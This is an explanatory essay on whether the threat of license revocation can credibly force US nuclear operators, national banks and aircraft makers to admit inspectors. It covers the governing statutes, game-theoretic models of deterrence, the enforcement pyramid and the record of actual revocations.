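# License Revocation as the Threat Behind Regulator Access

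## How a license gives a regulator access to a firm

A license is legal permission that a firm needs in order to operate. In the United States, a company needs an operating license to run a nuclear reactor, a charter to run a national bank and a production certificate to build aircraft in series. Governments usually attach an access condition to these permissions, a legal duty to let inspectors see the firm's premises, records, staff or systems. Because of that duty, a federal inspector can enter a privately owned nuclear power station and read the operators' log without suspecting any wrongdoing.

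A firm that breaks the access condition by turning inspectors away risks losing its license, because the regulator can revoke it as a last resort. Revocation here means the permanent withdrawal of a license as a sanction, so it does not include cases where a license expires, a firm surrenders it, or an insolvent bank closes. The threat has force only if it is credible, meaning that the firm expects the regulator to carry it out. A firm on which millions of people depend has some reason to doubt that the regulator would revoke its license, and how much reason depends partly on what the law allows the regulator to do.

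### Reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, licenses civilian reactors under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. An operating license lets a company run a finished plant. The Commission issues one after finding that the company built the plant as described in its application and will run it according to the Act and the agency's rules.

The access duty is in section 50.70 of those rules. The NRC's *Inspections* (2014) requires a license holder to open its records, premises and activities to the agency's inspectors. On request, the company must also provide a rent-free office with heat, light and janitorial service, private enough that nobody can watch or overhear the inspector. The agency suggests 250 square feet for a site with one reactor. Inspectors get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees" once they have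 shown identification and complied with the plant's security, radiation and safety controls. Employees may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. A February 2026 copy of the rule has the same wording on access.

Resident inspectors, regulators' employees stationed permanently at the firm, use that office. The NRC has kept them at plants since the late 1970s and assigns at least two to each. According to an NRC booklet on their working day, they are nuclear specialists who live in the community around the plant but may not socialize with its workers. Each morning an inspector passes through security like everyone else, goes to the control room to ask the operators about the plant's condition, and attends the managers' "Plan of the Day" meeting. Reporters who toured the Clinton reactor in Illinois with its inspectors, for WGLT's *Nuclear Regulatory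 Commission resident inspectors keep an eye on Clinton plant*, wore hearing protection and walked past barrels of discarded gloves on the way to the control building.

A right of access does not determine how much a regulator inspects. In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that cut its baseline inspection hours by an estimated 38% but kept the two resident inspectors at every plant (NRC, 2026). It will also do some inspections remotely where documents and interviews are enough, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

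Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. § 2236) allows the Commission to revoke a company's license if the company made a material false statement in its application or fails to run the plant according to the license. The Commission may also revoke a license when it learns of conditions that would have justified refusing the license at the start. The broadest ground is violation of "any of the terms and provisions of this chapter or of any regulation".

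Refusing inspectors is a ground for revocation even though that list does not name it, because refusal breaches section 50.70 and breach of any Commission regulation is a ground. The NRC's rule, *Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses, permits, and approvals for cause* (section 50.100), repeats the statutory grounds and adds breach of a Commission order. It also lets the agency act against a license "in whole or in part", so the agency can revoke only part of a license.

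Operators accept the possibility of revocation in advance. Under section 50.54(e) of the NRC's rules, every operating license is "subject to revocation, suspension, modification, or amendment for cause". The next paragraph of the rule requires the operator to answer the Commission's questions in writing and under oath, so that the Commission can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the license. An operator may therefore have to supply the evidence for its own punishment. Section 187 of the Atomic Energy Act makes every license subject to change when the Commission changes its rules, so the agency can expand the access duty of a plant that is already running. The access rule, section 50.70, dates from 1956, and regulators have amended it several times since.

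These rules may soon change again. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed rewriting its requirements for nearly every stage of a plant's life, including oversight. It cannot change Section 186, however, because Congress enacted it.

### Banks

The Comptroller of the Currency, an official of the Treasury Department, charters national banks, while states charter other banks under their own laws. A national charter creates the bank as a legal body, lets it take deposits and make loans, and subjects it to examination. Under section 481 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, *Appointment of examiners*, the Comptroller's examiners inspect every national bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. They may look into "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. They also examine the bank's affiliates, the companies tied to it by ownership or control, as far as needed to understand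 their dealings with the bank.

Banking law uses the term "forfeiture" where nuclear law uses "revocation," and it requires a court to find a violation first. Under *12 U.S.C. § 93*, a bank forfeits "all the rights, privileges, and franchises" it holds if its directors knowingly violate the national banking laws or knowingly let their staff do so. The Comptroller must sue in federal court to establish the violation. Separately, when a court convicts a national bank of money laundering, the Comptroller must give notice that he intends to terminate its charter and must schedule a hearing.

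Section 93 does not name shutting out examiners as a violation that could cost a bank its charter, but it covers violations of any provision of title 62 of the Revised Statutes, the old compilation that holds the national banking laws. The examination power in section 481 belongs to that title, so directors who knowingly barred examiners would have a hard time arguing that they had violated nothing. They could still try, because section 481 gives examiners a power without spelling out a matching duty for the bank.

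Congress left no such gap for affiliates. If an affiliate refuses examination, the bank's franchises become "subject to forfeiture", and the bank owes up to $5,000 for each day the refusal lasts. The Federal Reserve Act governs this forfeiture and also requires a court to find the violation first (U.S. Code, *Forfeiture of franchise of national banks for failure to comply*).

The clearest penalty for refusing inspection is that a bank can be put under a conservator or receiver. A receiver takes control of the bank from its owners and can run it, sell it or wind it up. Most of the legal grounds for this step concern a bank that has run out of money or is about to, but section 1821 of title 12 of the U.S. Code also lists "any refusal to submit the institution's books, papers, records, or affairs for inspection" to an examiner (ground E). Under the U.S. Code's *Appointment of receiver for a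 national bank*, the Comptroller may appoint a receiver on that ground "without prior notice or hearings", and the bank has 30 days to ask a court to undo the appointment.

A national bank that locks out its examiners can lose control of its business to a receiver before any judge has heard the case, although forfeiture of its charter for the same conduct would require a lawsuit first. Receivership is not strictly revocation, but it would be little better for shareholders.

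### Aircraft makers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs and, separately, the factories that build them. A production certificate lets a manufacturer make copies of an approved design under an FAA-approved quality system.

Section 44709 of title 49 of the U.S. Code gives the FAA's Administrator the power both to inspect and to punish. The Administrator may "reinspect at any time" the holder of a production certificate; Congress added these manufacturers to the section in 2003. Much as in banking, the section states the agency's power but not the firm's corresponding obligations. It has no detailed provisions on offices and unannounced visits like the NRC's.

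The grounds for revocation are also narrower than the NRC's. The Administrator may amend, modify, suspend or revoke any part of a certificate if the Administrator decides, after a reinspection or other investigation, that "safety in air commerce or air transportation and the public interest ...". The only other ground that applies to a manufacturer is violating the noise and sonic boom standards.

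Refusing inspectors is not a ground for a sanction under this section, and breaching an FAA regulation is not enough by itself. The agency would have to argue that safety requires it to act because it cannot vouch for aircraft from a factory it is not allowed to see. That argument is sensible, and the words "other investigation" mean that a manufacturer cannot block the case by blocking the reinspection. But the Administrator must also conclude that the public interest requires the sanction, and a large manufacturer whose customers are waiting for aircraft will have plenty of arguments that it does not.

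### The sanctions short of revocation

Regulators usually have options between doing nothing and ending a firm's business. The NRC's enforcement manual (2019) lists orders, civil penalties and the modification, suspension or revocation of a license as enforcement tools. A sanction ladder is a set of penalties that a regulator applies in order, from mild to severe, as a firm keeps refusing to comply.

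Fines are the mildest sanction, and Section 93 of the banking laws sets them in three tiers. A bank owes up to $5,000 a day for an ordinary violation, and up to $25,000 a day if the violation is part of a pattern, causes more than a minimal loss or brings the bank a gain. For knowing violations that cause a substantial loss or gain, it owes up to $1 million a day or 1 percent of its total assets, whichever is less, so the daily maximum is $1 million for any bank with more than $100 million in assets. A bank with $1 trillion in assets that paid this maximum every day for a year would pay $365 million, less than 0.04 percent of its assets. Agencies adjust these amounts for inflation, but they remain small relative to a large bank's assets, and a board with something to hide might well decide to pay.

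The next sanction above a fine is a conditional order, which lets a firm continue or restart operations only if it meets stated requirements, such as giving inspectors particular records by a particular date. A cap limits how much a firm may produce, or how large it may grow, until it satisfies the regulator. The firm keeps earning at its present size but loses the growth it had planned.

A shutdown order goes further by requiring the firm to stop operating, though the firm keeps its license. Under the NRC's license conditions, for example, if the agency finds that emergency planning around a reactor is inadequate and nobody corrects the deficiencies within four months, the Commission decides whether to shut the reactor down until someone does. Suspension withdraws all or part of the license for a time. Both may leave the plant's machinery idle, but they differ legally, mainly in what the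 firm must regain before it can restart.

Revocation is the most severe sanction, but the ranking of the sanctions below it is only approximate. A cap that lasts for years can cost a growing firm more than a month's shutdown, and a conditional order can come before a shutdown or set the terms for ending one. Regulators also do not always have to escalate one step at a time. Section 44709 does not require the FAA to modify a certificate before suspending it, or to suspend it before revoking it.

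The penalties depend on one another. A firm that ignores a fine has to fear a cap, and if it ignores the cap, it has to fear a shutdown. If the firm is sure that the regulator will never revoke its license, the worst it has to fear is the next most severe penalty, for as long as the regulator is willing to keep that in place.

### The firm that the public cannot spare

The drafters of these laws appear to have seen this difficulty. Section 188 of the Atomic Energy Act allows the Commission to take over a plant whose license it has revoked and have it operated, with compensation to the owner, where "the public convenience and necessity" requires the plant to keep running. Before shutting a reactor over emergency planning, the Commission must consider whether there are "other compelling reasons for continued operation". The Comptroller must weigh the local community's need for deposit and credit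 services when deciding whether to terminate the charter of a bank convicted of money laundering. The FAA, as noted, must consider the public interest as well as safety.

Each of these provisions is reasonable. Together they show the managers of a large utility, bank or aircraft maker that the regulator must or may consider what the public would lose if the firm lost its license, as well as what the firm did. The larger the firm, the larger that loss. Managers also know that regulators rarely revoke major firms' licenses. Such a firm may let inspectors in out of habit, concern for its reputation or fear of lesser sanctions. It is much less clear that it does so for fear of losing its license.

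As of October 2026, the United States appears to have had no federal license to revoke for developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), only proposals to create one.

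## When a threat to revoke is strong enough to make a firm comply

Whether the managers of a large firm should fear for its license is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let A stand for what it would cost the firm to let inspectors in. That includes the time of the staff who deal with them and the risk that trade secrets leak, but for a firm tempted to refuse, the biggest item is probably whatever the inspectors would find. Let L stand for what the firm would lose if the regulator revoked its license, and p for the chance of revocation after a refusal, as the managers themselves judge it. Refusing then costs the firm p times L on average, and a firm that cares only about money admits the inspectors if

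p × L > A, which is the same as p > A / L.

The ratio A/L is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of losing the license at which the firm does better by granting access than by refusing it.

Suppose that access would cost a firm $1 billion and revocation would cost it $400 billion. (All figures in this example and its variations below are invented.) The threshold probability is then 0.25%, or one chance in 400, so almost any risk of revocation should be enough to make the firm grant access.

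But p depends on how the regulator weighs the public's gain from revoking, B, against the public's cost, C. A closed firm has nothing left to inspect, so B comes from access to whichever firms take over the business and from the warning to everyone else. C is the lost service, the lost jobs and the damage to other businesses. A regulator that weighs only B and C will revoke only if B is greater. If C is $300 billion and B is $20 billion, revoking would leave the public $280 billion worse off, and managers who can work this out will put p close to zero.

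Suppose the regulator can impose a cap instead of revoking the license, as regulators have done with a large bank's assets and an aircraft maker's output. The cap costs the firm $15 billion in lost growth and costs the public $5 billion. It is also worth $20 billion to the public, because the firm can end it by admitting the inspectors. The managers know that the regulator gains by imposing the cap, so they put p, the probability that it will, at 0.8. Refusing access then has an expected cost of $12 billion, twelve times the cost of access, so they comply.

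| | Revocation | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the firm | $400bn | $15bn |
| Threshold probability when A is $1bn | 0.25% | 6.7% |
| Public gain, B | $20bn | $20bn |
| Public cost, C | $300bn | $5bn |
| Managers' estimate of p | close to 0 | 0.8 |
| Expected cost of refusing | close to 0 | $12bn |

The result in the revocation column is less certain than it looks, because "close to zero" has to mean less than one in 400. Managers who thought there was a 1% chance that a stubborn official would revoke the license would expect to lose $4 billion and would give in. Few people can confidently tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.5% chance.

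The cap also works poorly on a firm with a lot to hide. If inspectors would uncover something that cost the firm $50 billion, a $15 billion cap would not make it comply even if the cap were certain. Revocation would need a p of 12.5% to do so.

### Why size works in both directions

A larger firm has more to lose, so L rises and the threshold A/L falls. It also has more customers, workers and lenders who would suffer if it closed, so C rises and p falls. If A stays the same and the firm doubles in size, L doubles, so the threat weakens only if p drops by more than half.

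Suppose that C is always three-quarters of L and that the managers do not know how much the regulator values revoking. They think B is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $40 billion, and p is the chance that B exceeds C. A firm with $4 billion at stake faces a p of 92.5% and an expected loss of $3.7 billion. With $27 billion at stake, p is about 49% and the expected loss is about $13 billion. With $54 billion at stake, C is above the highest value of B the managers think possible, so p is zero and the threat has no force. On these assumptions, middle-sized firms face the largest expected loss.

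The result depends on the upper limit on B. If managers can imagine a scandal or a fatal accident after which officials would accept almost any public cost, p never reaches zero, and L may still be large enough to make the firm comply. A firm may also judge p differently in the month after a disaster than in an ordinary year, although its license and the law are the same.

Size is only a rough guide to C. A big bank whose depositors could move to its rivals within a week may be easy to close, while a small firm that is the only maker of a part every hospital uses may be impossible to close. L depends on how much of the firm's income needs the license. When New York's bank regulator threatened to revoke Standard Chartered's license in 2012, the bank stood to lose far more than its local business.

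A may also grow with size, because a larger firm has more valuable secrets and perhaps more to hide. If A doubles whenever L doubles, the threshold stays the same and any fall in p weakens the threat. The argument that large firms are easier to coerce therefore assumes that they lose about as much from access as small firms do. This is plausible for office space and staff time, but much less so for secrets.

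### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

A regulator for whom C exceeds B faces a problem that the economist Schelling (1960) analyzed for wars, strikes and extortion in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Such a threat is distinctive, he wrote, because the person making it has no incentive to carry it out before the event or after. If the other side defies it, the threat has already failed, and carrying it out would only do damage. To be believed, the threatener must commit himself in advance by making it worse for him to back down than to go ahead. He might stake his reputation on the threat, bind himself by contract to a third party, or hand the decision to an agent whose salary depends on carrying it out and who suffers none of the damage.

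An independent safety agency is a little like that agent, since its officials answer for accidents but not for electricity prices. But the American statutes make it less so by directing officials to consider the public's need for the service. Schelling warned that any loophole the other side can see weakens a commitment, because once the threat has failed, both parties will look for a way out. A phrase like "the public interest" is such a loophole, and a firm's lawyers can see it as well as the agency's can. Congress was probably still right to include it, since the alternative is to bind an official to do $300 billion of damage because a firm refused to let inspectors in.

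Some threats are credible without any commitment device. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that nobody supposed Churchill had rechecked his calculations before promising to fight on the beaches, whereas declaring war over Poland was a decision of policy. Everyone expects a regulator to close a reactor that is about to leak, just as everyone expected Britain to defend its beaches. Revoking the license of a plant that runs well but has turned its inspectors away is much more like declaring war over Poland, because the firm may doubt that the regulator will do it.

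In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling also asked whether a threat that is too big can be scaled down by using a lottery to decide whether to carry it out. He analyzed a game in which one side can comply or defy and the other has threatened to punish defiance. If defying gains 1 when it goes unpunished and loses X when it is punished, the threat works when the probability of punishment is greater than 1/(1 + X). This is the threshold probability A/L in other units. Compared with complying, the firm gains A if it refuses with impunity and loses L − A if the regulator revokes its license, so X is L/A − 1 and 1/(1 + X) equals A/L.

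He prefers a small probability to certainty because threats sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to their size. The firm may misunderstand the message, or may already have committed itself to refusing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the firm will refuse whatever the regulator threatens, that access is worth $20 billion to the public, and that revocation would leave the public $280 billion worse off. A threat of certain revocation gains $18 billion on average (90% of $20 billion) and loses $28 billion (10% of $280 billion), so the regulator would do better to make no threat. A threat of a 1% chance of revocation is still above the 0.25% threshold, so it gains the same $18 billion but loses only $0.28 billion.

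No agency could decide by lottery whether to revoke a license, but it can start a process whose outcome it does not fully control. Schelling's example, just before his chapter "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver speeds up until they are both at real risk of a crash, and demands that the hitchhiker throw the gun out of the window. He cannot make this threat without sharing the risk.

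Opening a revocation case may have a similar effect. Once the Comptroller has given notice that he intends to end a convicted bank's charter, he can still spare the bank, but he cannot control how its depositors react to the news. Their reaction might create a credible one-in-400 chance of disaster even if every official involved would prefer to avoid it. The public runs that risk too, so officials may hesitate even to open the case.

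Schelling advised breaking a threat into pieces. A donor country that threatens to end all foreign aid over one misused dollar will not be believed, but it can cut the aid a little for each misuse, and the first few cuts make the rest believable. This matters for inspection because firms rarely refuse outright. The lecture notes *Credible commitments* describe "salami tactics", in which an opponent takes steps too small to trigger the threatened response. A firm can withhold one file, postpone an interview and move a meeting to another building without any single refusal being serious enough to justify revoking its license. The regulator can respond to each small refusal with a small penalty. Schelling also recommended penalties that start mildly and do more harm the longer the other side holds out, as a cap does.

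### Punishing one firm to warn the others

Part of B is the warning to other firms, so a regulator might revoke one license at a loss to protect its authority over the rest. Selten (1974) found a flaw in this reasoning in *The Chain Store Paradox*. In his game, a company owns shops in several towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The company can respond with a price war, which hurts them both, or share the market. A fully rational company never fights, even though fighting the first few rivals seems like a sensible way to deter the others. In the last town, nobody is left to deter, so the company will share the market and the rival will enter. The rival in the next-to-last town knows that a fight there would deter no one, so it enters too, and the same reasoning applies in each earlier town, back to the first.

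Selten thought the common-sense answer was a more plausible account of how people behave, and he called the disagreement a paradox. Econlib uses the game to illustrate his idea of subgame perfection, which rules out any plan containing a threat the player would not carry out when the moment came. Trockel (1986) confirmed that formal analysis of the game as Selten set it up does not support effective deterrence.

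Economists have found ways around the result. Rosenthal argued in 1981 that a player should assign his own probability to each later move, as he would in a decision that involved nobody else, and then work backward from the end. The firm treats p this way in the model above, and it need not set p at exactly zero. Trockel also discusses 1982 papers by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, that restored deterrence by adding a little doubt. If rivals think there is a small chance that the company enjoys price wars, a company that hates them can profit from fighting early, because the rivals cannot tell which kind of company they face.

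A regulator could exploit the same doubt, but only if other licensees see what it does. With a hundred licensees, revoking one license warns ninety-nine other firms. With three, it warns only two, so B is much smaller in the markets where firms are likely to be large. The firm that loses its license also has to resemble the firms the regulator wants to influence. Revoking a small firm's license shows that the regulator will act when C is small, which a giant's managers already believed.

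### Who pays for the punishment

Coffee (1981) described a related problem with fines in *No Soul to Damn*, an article on punishing corporations. He called it the deterrence trap. To deter a crime that would gain a company $1 million when the chance of conviction is 25%, the fine must exceed $4 million. If the chance of conviction is 8%, the fine must exceed $12.5 million, which a company with only $10 million cannot pay. Fines therefore cannot deter this company once the chance of conviction falls below 10%. That 10% is the crime's gain divided by the company's wealth, so it is a threshold probability with wealth in place of L.

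Coffee's probabilities of punishment are low because corporate crimes are easy to hide. An inspector who is turned away knows about the refusal at once, so if a firm that refuses openly is still unlikely to be punished, the reason must be the regulator's reluctance to punish. Refusals are harder to detect when they are disguised, for example when staff alter a log or leave a meeting off the calendar.

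Coffee also offered an explanation for the reluctance. A large fine hurts shareholders first, then bondholders and other creditors, then workers who lose their jobs, and finally customers who pay higher prices. Judges and prosecutors hold back because they can see this. In the electrical equipment price-fixing cases that began in the 1950s, the average corporate fine was $16,550, and General Electric's, the largest, was $437,500, or 0.1% of its total profit. Between 1967 and 1970 the Justice Department asked for the maximum fine, then $50,000 per count, in less than a third of the cases it won. In 1979, after a plant closure put 1,500 people out of work, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accepted an outcome that it had already obtained a court order to prevent. These are competition cases, not licensing cases. But officials who hesitated to seek $50,000 per count seem unlikely to be bolder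 about closing a company, and managers could reasonably take that into account when choosing a value for p.

His remedy was an "equity fine", in which the company issues new shares to a fund for crime victims. Existing shareholders then own less of the company, but its cash, factories and jobs stay as they were. In the model's terms, this sanction harms the firm a great deal and the public little, which is also what made the cap believable. An equity fine can also be larger than a cash fine, because a company's market value is usually far greater than its cash on hand.

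The simple model also leaves out the fact that particular managers make the firm's decisions. Coffee gives the example of a crime with a 40% risk of detection, which is too high for the corporation to find attractive. But the middle manager who would commit it faces a 50% chance of dismissal if he obeys the law and misses his profit target, so he may well go ahead. Something similar could happen with access. A plant manager who expects the inspectors' findings to close his plant has his own A and L, and the threat to the corporation's license may hardly affect them. Coffee concluded that law enforcement has to pursue the individual as well as the firm.

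### The enforcement pyramid

A better-known answer to the problem of the oversized threat comes from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), which proposes that an agency hold a range of sanctions and move up through them as a firm goes on resisting. The book draws the range as a pyramid, with the width of each layer showing how often the agency uses it. Persuasion forms the base. Above it come warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution, and then a plant shutdown or suspension of the license, with permanent revocation at the tip. The regulator should begin cooperatively, punish when the firm cheats, and return to cooperation when the firm does.

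Ayres and Braithwaite argued that an agency's implied plea to "cooperate or else" carries little weight when its only real power is to revoke a license. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is so drastic that it is politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offenses. A harsher law can even lead to less enforcement. They pointed out that juries who think death too severe a penalty for rape will not convict rapists, and that many police officers will not arrest drunk drivers if prison is mandatory. Schelling's advice to remove discretion carries a similar risk, because an official who has no choice about the penalty may ignore the offense.

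The pyramid also discourages firms from stalling. A firm does well to resist if the worst outcome is a negotiated settlement, since delay saves money and may win concessions. Resisting is no longer worthwhile if each month of it brings a heavier penalty. A firm facing several possible sanctions also has to estimate the chance of each one, which is costly even with good lawyers and gives the agency some room to bluff.

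The book's most disputed idea is the "benign big gun", an agency that has enormous powers and almost never uses them. Ayres and Braithwaite took it from a study of 96 Australian regulators. One group included the Reserve Bank, which could take over banks, and the Broadcasting Tribunal, which could revoke licenses. These agencies hardly ever used their great powers or prosecuted anyone. Ayres and Braithwaite suggested that a more severe top sanction leads to more regulation through cooperation, even if the agency never imposes the sanction. They admitted that their data could not measure whether the agencies were effective.

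An agency that never revokes a license would have the same record whether it had frightened every firm into obeying, its firms found it inexpensive to comply, or it had stopped asking for anything they would refuse. Ayres and Braithwaite knew that a threat can depend largely on appearances. They cite Keith Hawkins's study of British water pollution inspectors, who presented prosecution as inevitable and dreadful when the actual fines were trivial. They also saw that an agency with an awesome power it rarely uses can lose in court, or be forced to back down politically, the first time it tries to use it. After that, firms will think it less likely to carry out any later threat.

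### Criticism of the pyramid, and the replies

*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, an article on how people react to being regulated this way, calls the pyramid arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement of recent years. That influence has attracted criticism, including doubts about where on the pyramid regulators should start. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes regulators of energy-efficiency rules who turned the pyramid upside down. They were strict while the rules were new and nobody was sure how to comply, and became more flexible once they knew which firms were willing. The piece counts this as responsive regulation in practice, and the regulators did adjust to what firms did. But it goes against the advice to try persuasion first, and it would suit a regulator whose inspectors are visiting a firm for the first time.

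*Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) compares the pyramid with two alternatives, an approach that responds to a firm's reasons for breaking the rules and risk-based regulation, which concentrates effort where the potential harm is greatest. A firm's reasons can matter for access. A firm that refuses because it fears leaks might give way if the regulator offered better confidentiality, and the regulator would be slow to discover this by raising the penalty.

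*Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* objects more directly to the benign big gun. It draws on research by Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues, who found that nonviolent civilian movements against governments succeed twice as often as armed ones, and that a violent fringe makes a peaceful movement less effective. The article concludes that the big gun fails as a general theory of how to influence people. Revoking a license is very different from armed struggle, so the findings are only weak direct evidence about banks or reactors. They do undermine the claim that a harsher final sanction always makes persuasion work better.

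Braithwaite's web page *Responsive regulation* lists publications that he says show the theory to be effective, including Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues' 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime and Ka Wai Choi and colleagues' study of company disclosure rules. Braithwaite, one of the theory's founders, chose these publications himself. Corporate crime and disclosure are also areas in which an agency can usually punish a company without depriving the public of anything it needs. Success there would support having several sanctions and using them in order, but it would not show whether a bank or utility that millions of people rely on believes the regulator would revoke its license.

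## How often reactor licenses, bank charters and production certificates are revoked

Past revocations are one way to judge whether a regulator would revoke a large firm's license. No US power reactor appears to have lost its operating license as a penalty, and no large aircraft maker appears to have lost its production certificate. By autumn 2024 the Comptroller of the Currency had never used the power Congress created in 1992 to revoke the charter of a bank convicted of money laundering. But the NRC and the FAA have both revoked the licenses of small businesses such as radiographers, repair shops and charter airlines.

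### Reactors

The NRC publishes two records of its penalties. Its *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* lists the agency's more serious actions since 1996 against commercial, decommissioned, research and test reactors, and its categories include orders to modify, suspend or revoke a license. The *Office of Enforcement Annual Reports* links to a report for each fiscal year from 1998 to 2025. Neither record covers the years before 1996, and the annual reports for 2005 and 2006 count security cases without describing them. That omission probably matters little here, because an agency could hardly keep the forced closure of a nuclear power station secret.

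The NRC rarely uses even its milder penalties on reactors. Its *Enforcement Program Annual Report* lists 73 escalated actions for 2024. Of these, 54 were notices of violation without a fine, and 14 were notices with proposed fines totaling $188,000. All 14 proposed fines were for firms that use nuclear materials, not for reactor operators. The other five actions were orders: three recorded promises that firms had made in negotiation, one barred its target from NRC-licensed work, and one imposed a fine. For 2025, Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 actions, 23 of them against operating reactors. The proposed fines totaled $203,400, and again none was for a reactor.

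Many NRC notices of violation carry no fine, partly by design. The agency rates reactor inspection findings by color, from green through white and yellow to red, and does not normally fine the operator unless a violation has had actual consequences. It takes a large share of notices without fines as evidence that most firms find and fix their own violations. A critic could take the same numbers as evidence that the NRC has stopped punishing reactor operators.

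The nearest thing to a revocation at a power reactor happened at Indian Point, north of New York City. Consolidated Edison shut Unit 1 in October 1974 because its emergency cooling system did not meet federal requirements. In September 1979 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, filed its *Petition for Decommissioning of Indian Point Unit 1 and Suspension of Operations*, which asked the NRC to revoke the unit's license immediately. According to *Approval of Decommissioning Plan and Amendment of License for Indian Point*, a memorandum by the NRC's executive director (Taylor 1996), the agency ordered the company in February 1980 to explain why it should not lose the license. The company consented a month later, and in June the NRC revoked its authority to operate the unit.

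By then the reactor had been idle for more than five years. The company had little left to lose and no customer was relying on the unit for electricity, so L and C in the earlier model were both close to zero. The license survived because the company still needed permission to possess the spent fuel, and because Unit 1's buildings held systems that the neighboring Unit 2 used. In 1996 the NRC's staff were still asking the Commission to convert it into a license to possess the plant but not run it. The petition had also asked for a suspension of operations at Units 2 and 3, which both still had operating licenses in 1996.

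In January 1999 the NRC published *Order Revoking Construction Permit No. CPPR–154* (1999), which ended permission to build a reactor in Washington State that its owner never finished. The order will turn up in a Federal Register search for reactor revocations, but the word "revoked" can also mislead here because nobody lost a working plant.

The NRC's 2022 decisions on Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Turkey Point in Florida are more easily confused with revocations. In 2019 and 2020 the NRC had renewed both plants' licenses for a second time, allowing them to run into the early 2050s. In 2022 it cut the end dates back to the early 2030s, when the first renewals would have run out. The Breakthrough Institute's *NRC revises previously issued subsequent license renewal for existing nuclear power plants*, which criticizes the change, refers at one point to "revoking the licenses."

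The Commission was correcting its own legal reasoning. Applicants for renewal can rely on a general environmental study for issues common to all plants. The rule that allows this refers to applicants for "an initial renewed license," according to a notice reposted in Three Mile Island Alert's *Comments requested on Peach Bottom Atomic Power Stations License rollback*. An earlier Commission had decided that second renewals qualified too. Environmental groups objected, and the 2022 Commission agreed with them on that point. The NRC's chairman, Christopher Hanson, described the change as legal and procedural, not as a judgment on the effects of running plants beyond 60 years. Commissioner David Wright dissented and called the reversal arbitrary. Nobody accused either operator of an offense, and both plants kept running, with about a decade to get the later expiration dates back. When the NRC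 wanted to punish Peach Bottom in 1987, it ordered a shutdown and left the license in place.

### Small nuclear licensees

The NRC also licenses firms that use radioactive material, and it does revoke these licenses. Its *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Materials Licensees* covers actions against these firms from 1996. *KTL Roudebush Testing, Kansas City, MO; Order Revoking License* (2005) and *Mattingly Testing Services, Inc. Molt, MT; Order Revoking License (Effective Immediately)* (2010) are both orders against industrial radiographers, which use radioactive sources to inspect the inside of metal parts. Mattingly's license had more than five years left to run.

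The NRC revokes licenses for unpaid fees so routinely that it has a template, *Order Revoking License Within 30 Days Based on Nonpayment of License Fees*. The template has blanks for the firm's name and address and a sample debt of $5,253.33, including late charges and a processing fee. The order lapses if the firm pays within 30 days. Otherwise, the firm must stop work and dispose of its radioactive material within 60 days. The firm can later pay its debts and apply for a new license, so the penalty is milder than the permanent withdrawal a reactor operator might fear.

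Revoking a license does not always secure compliance. In August 1993 the NRC revoked the license of J & L Engineering, a company that used portable nuclear gauges, for not paying its fees. The company kept the gauges, and the agency cited it for this in October 1994. Four months later the NRC issued a license for the same gauges to another firm with the same address and telephone number. J & L's president had acted as that firm's agent and consultant. The agency suspended the second license in September 1995.

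### Banks and the 1992 law

A national bank can lose its charter in several ways. The easiest to test is the one Congress designed for a specific crime, because it is triggered by a conviction, which is on the public record. Congress passed this provision, now 12 U.S.C. § 93(d), in 1992 as part of a campaign against money laundering. The Comptroller of the Currency must give notice and schedule a hearing after some convictions and may do so after others, but many crimes have no effect under the provision.

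| Conviction | What section 93(d) requires |
|---|---|
| The bank, for money laundering (sections 1956 and 1957 of title 18) | The Comptroller must give notice and schedule a hearing |
| The bank, for crimes such as failing to report suspicious activity (sections 5322 and 5324 of title 31) | The Comptroller may give notice and schedule a hearing |
| The bank, for conspiracy under the general conspiracy law (section 371 of title 18) | Nothing |
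| The bank, for obstructing a bank examination | Nothing |
| The bank's holding company only, for any crime | Nothing |

The fourth row is the most striking for a study of inspectors. Congress requires the Comptroller to begin a hearing on a bank's charter if the bank launders money, but not if it obstructs its examiners. He could still sue for forfeiture over obstruction under the older part of section 93.

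A bank can keep its charter even after a mandatory hearing. The Comptroller must consider the local community's need for banking services, whether directors or senior executives knew of the crime, and whether the bank had policies meant to prevent it, cooperated with investigators, and has since added controls. A guilty bank can still improve its case by cooperating and adding controls after the crime comes to light. The cooperation factor gives it a reason to open its records to investigators, which is roughly the effect an access condition is supposed to have.

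American Banker's *The anti-money-laundering lever that regulators have never used* reported in autumn 2024 that no regulator had ever used the 32-year-old provision for revoking bank charters over money laundering. Banks had avoided it in different ways.

Riggs National Bank, in Washington, held more than $10 million for the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. In 2005 it pleaded guilty to violating the Bank Secrecy Act, the main law requiring banks to keep records and report suspicious dealings. The Comptroller could probably choose whether to hold a hearing on revoking its charter for that crime. But by the time the plea deal was complete, PNC, a larger bank, had agreed to buy Riggs. Section 93(d) does not apply to a buyer who acquires a guilty bank in good faith, so such a sale removes the threat of revocation. This exemption is sensible, since few buyers would rescue a bank that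 was about to lose its charter. It also lets the owners of a guilty bank escape forfeiture by selling, though perhaps at a lower price.

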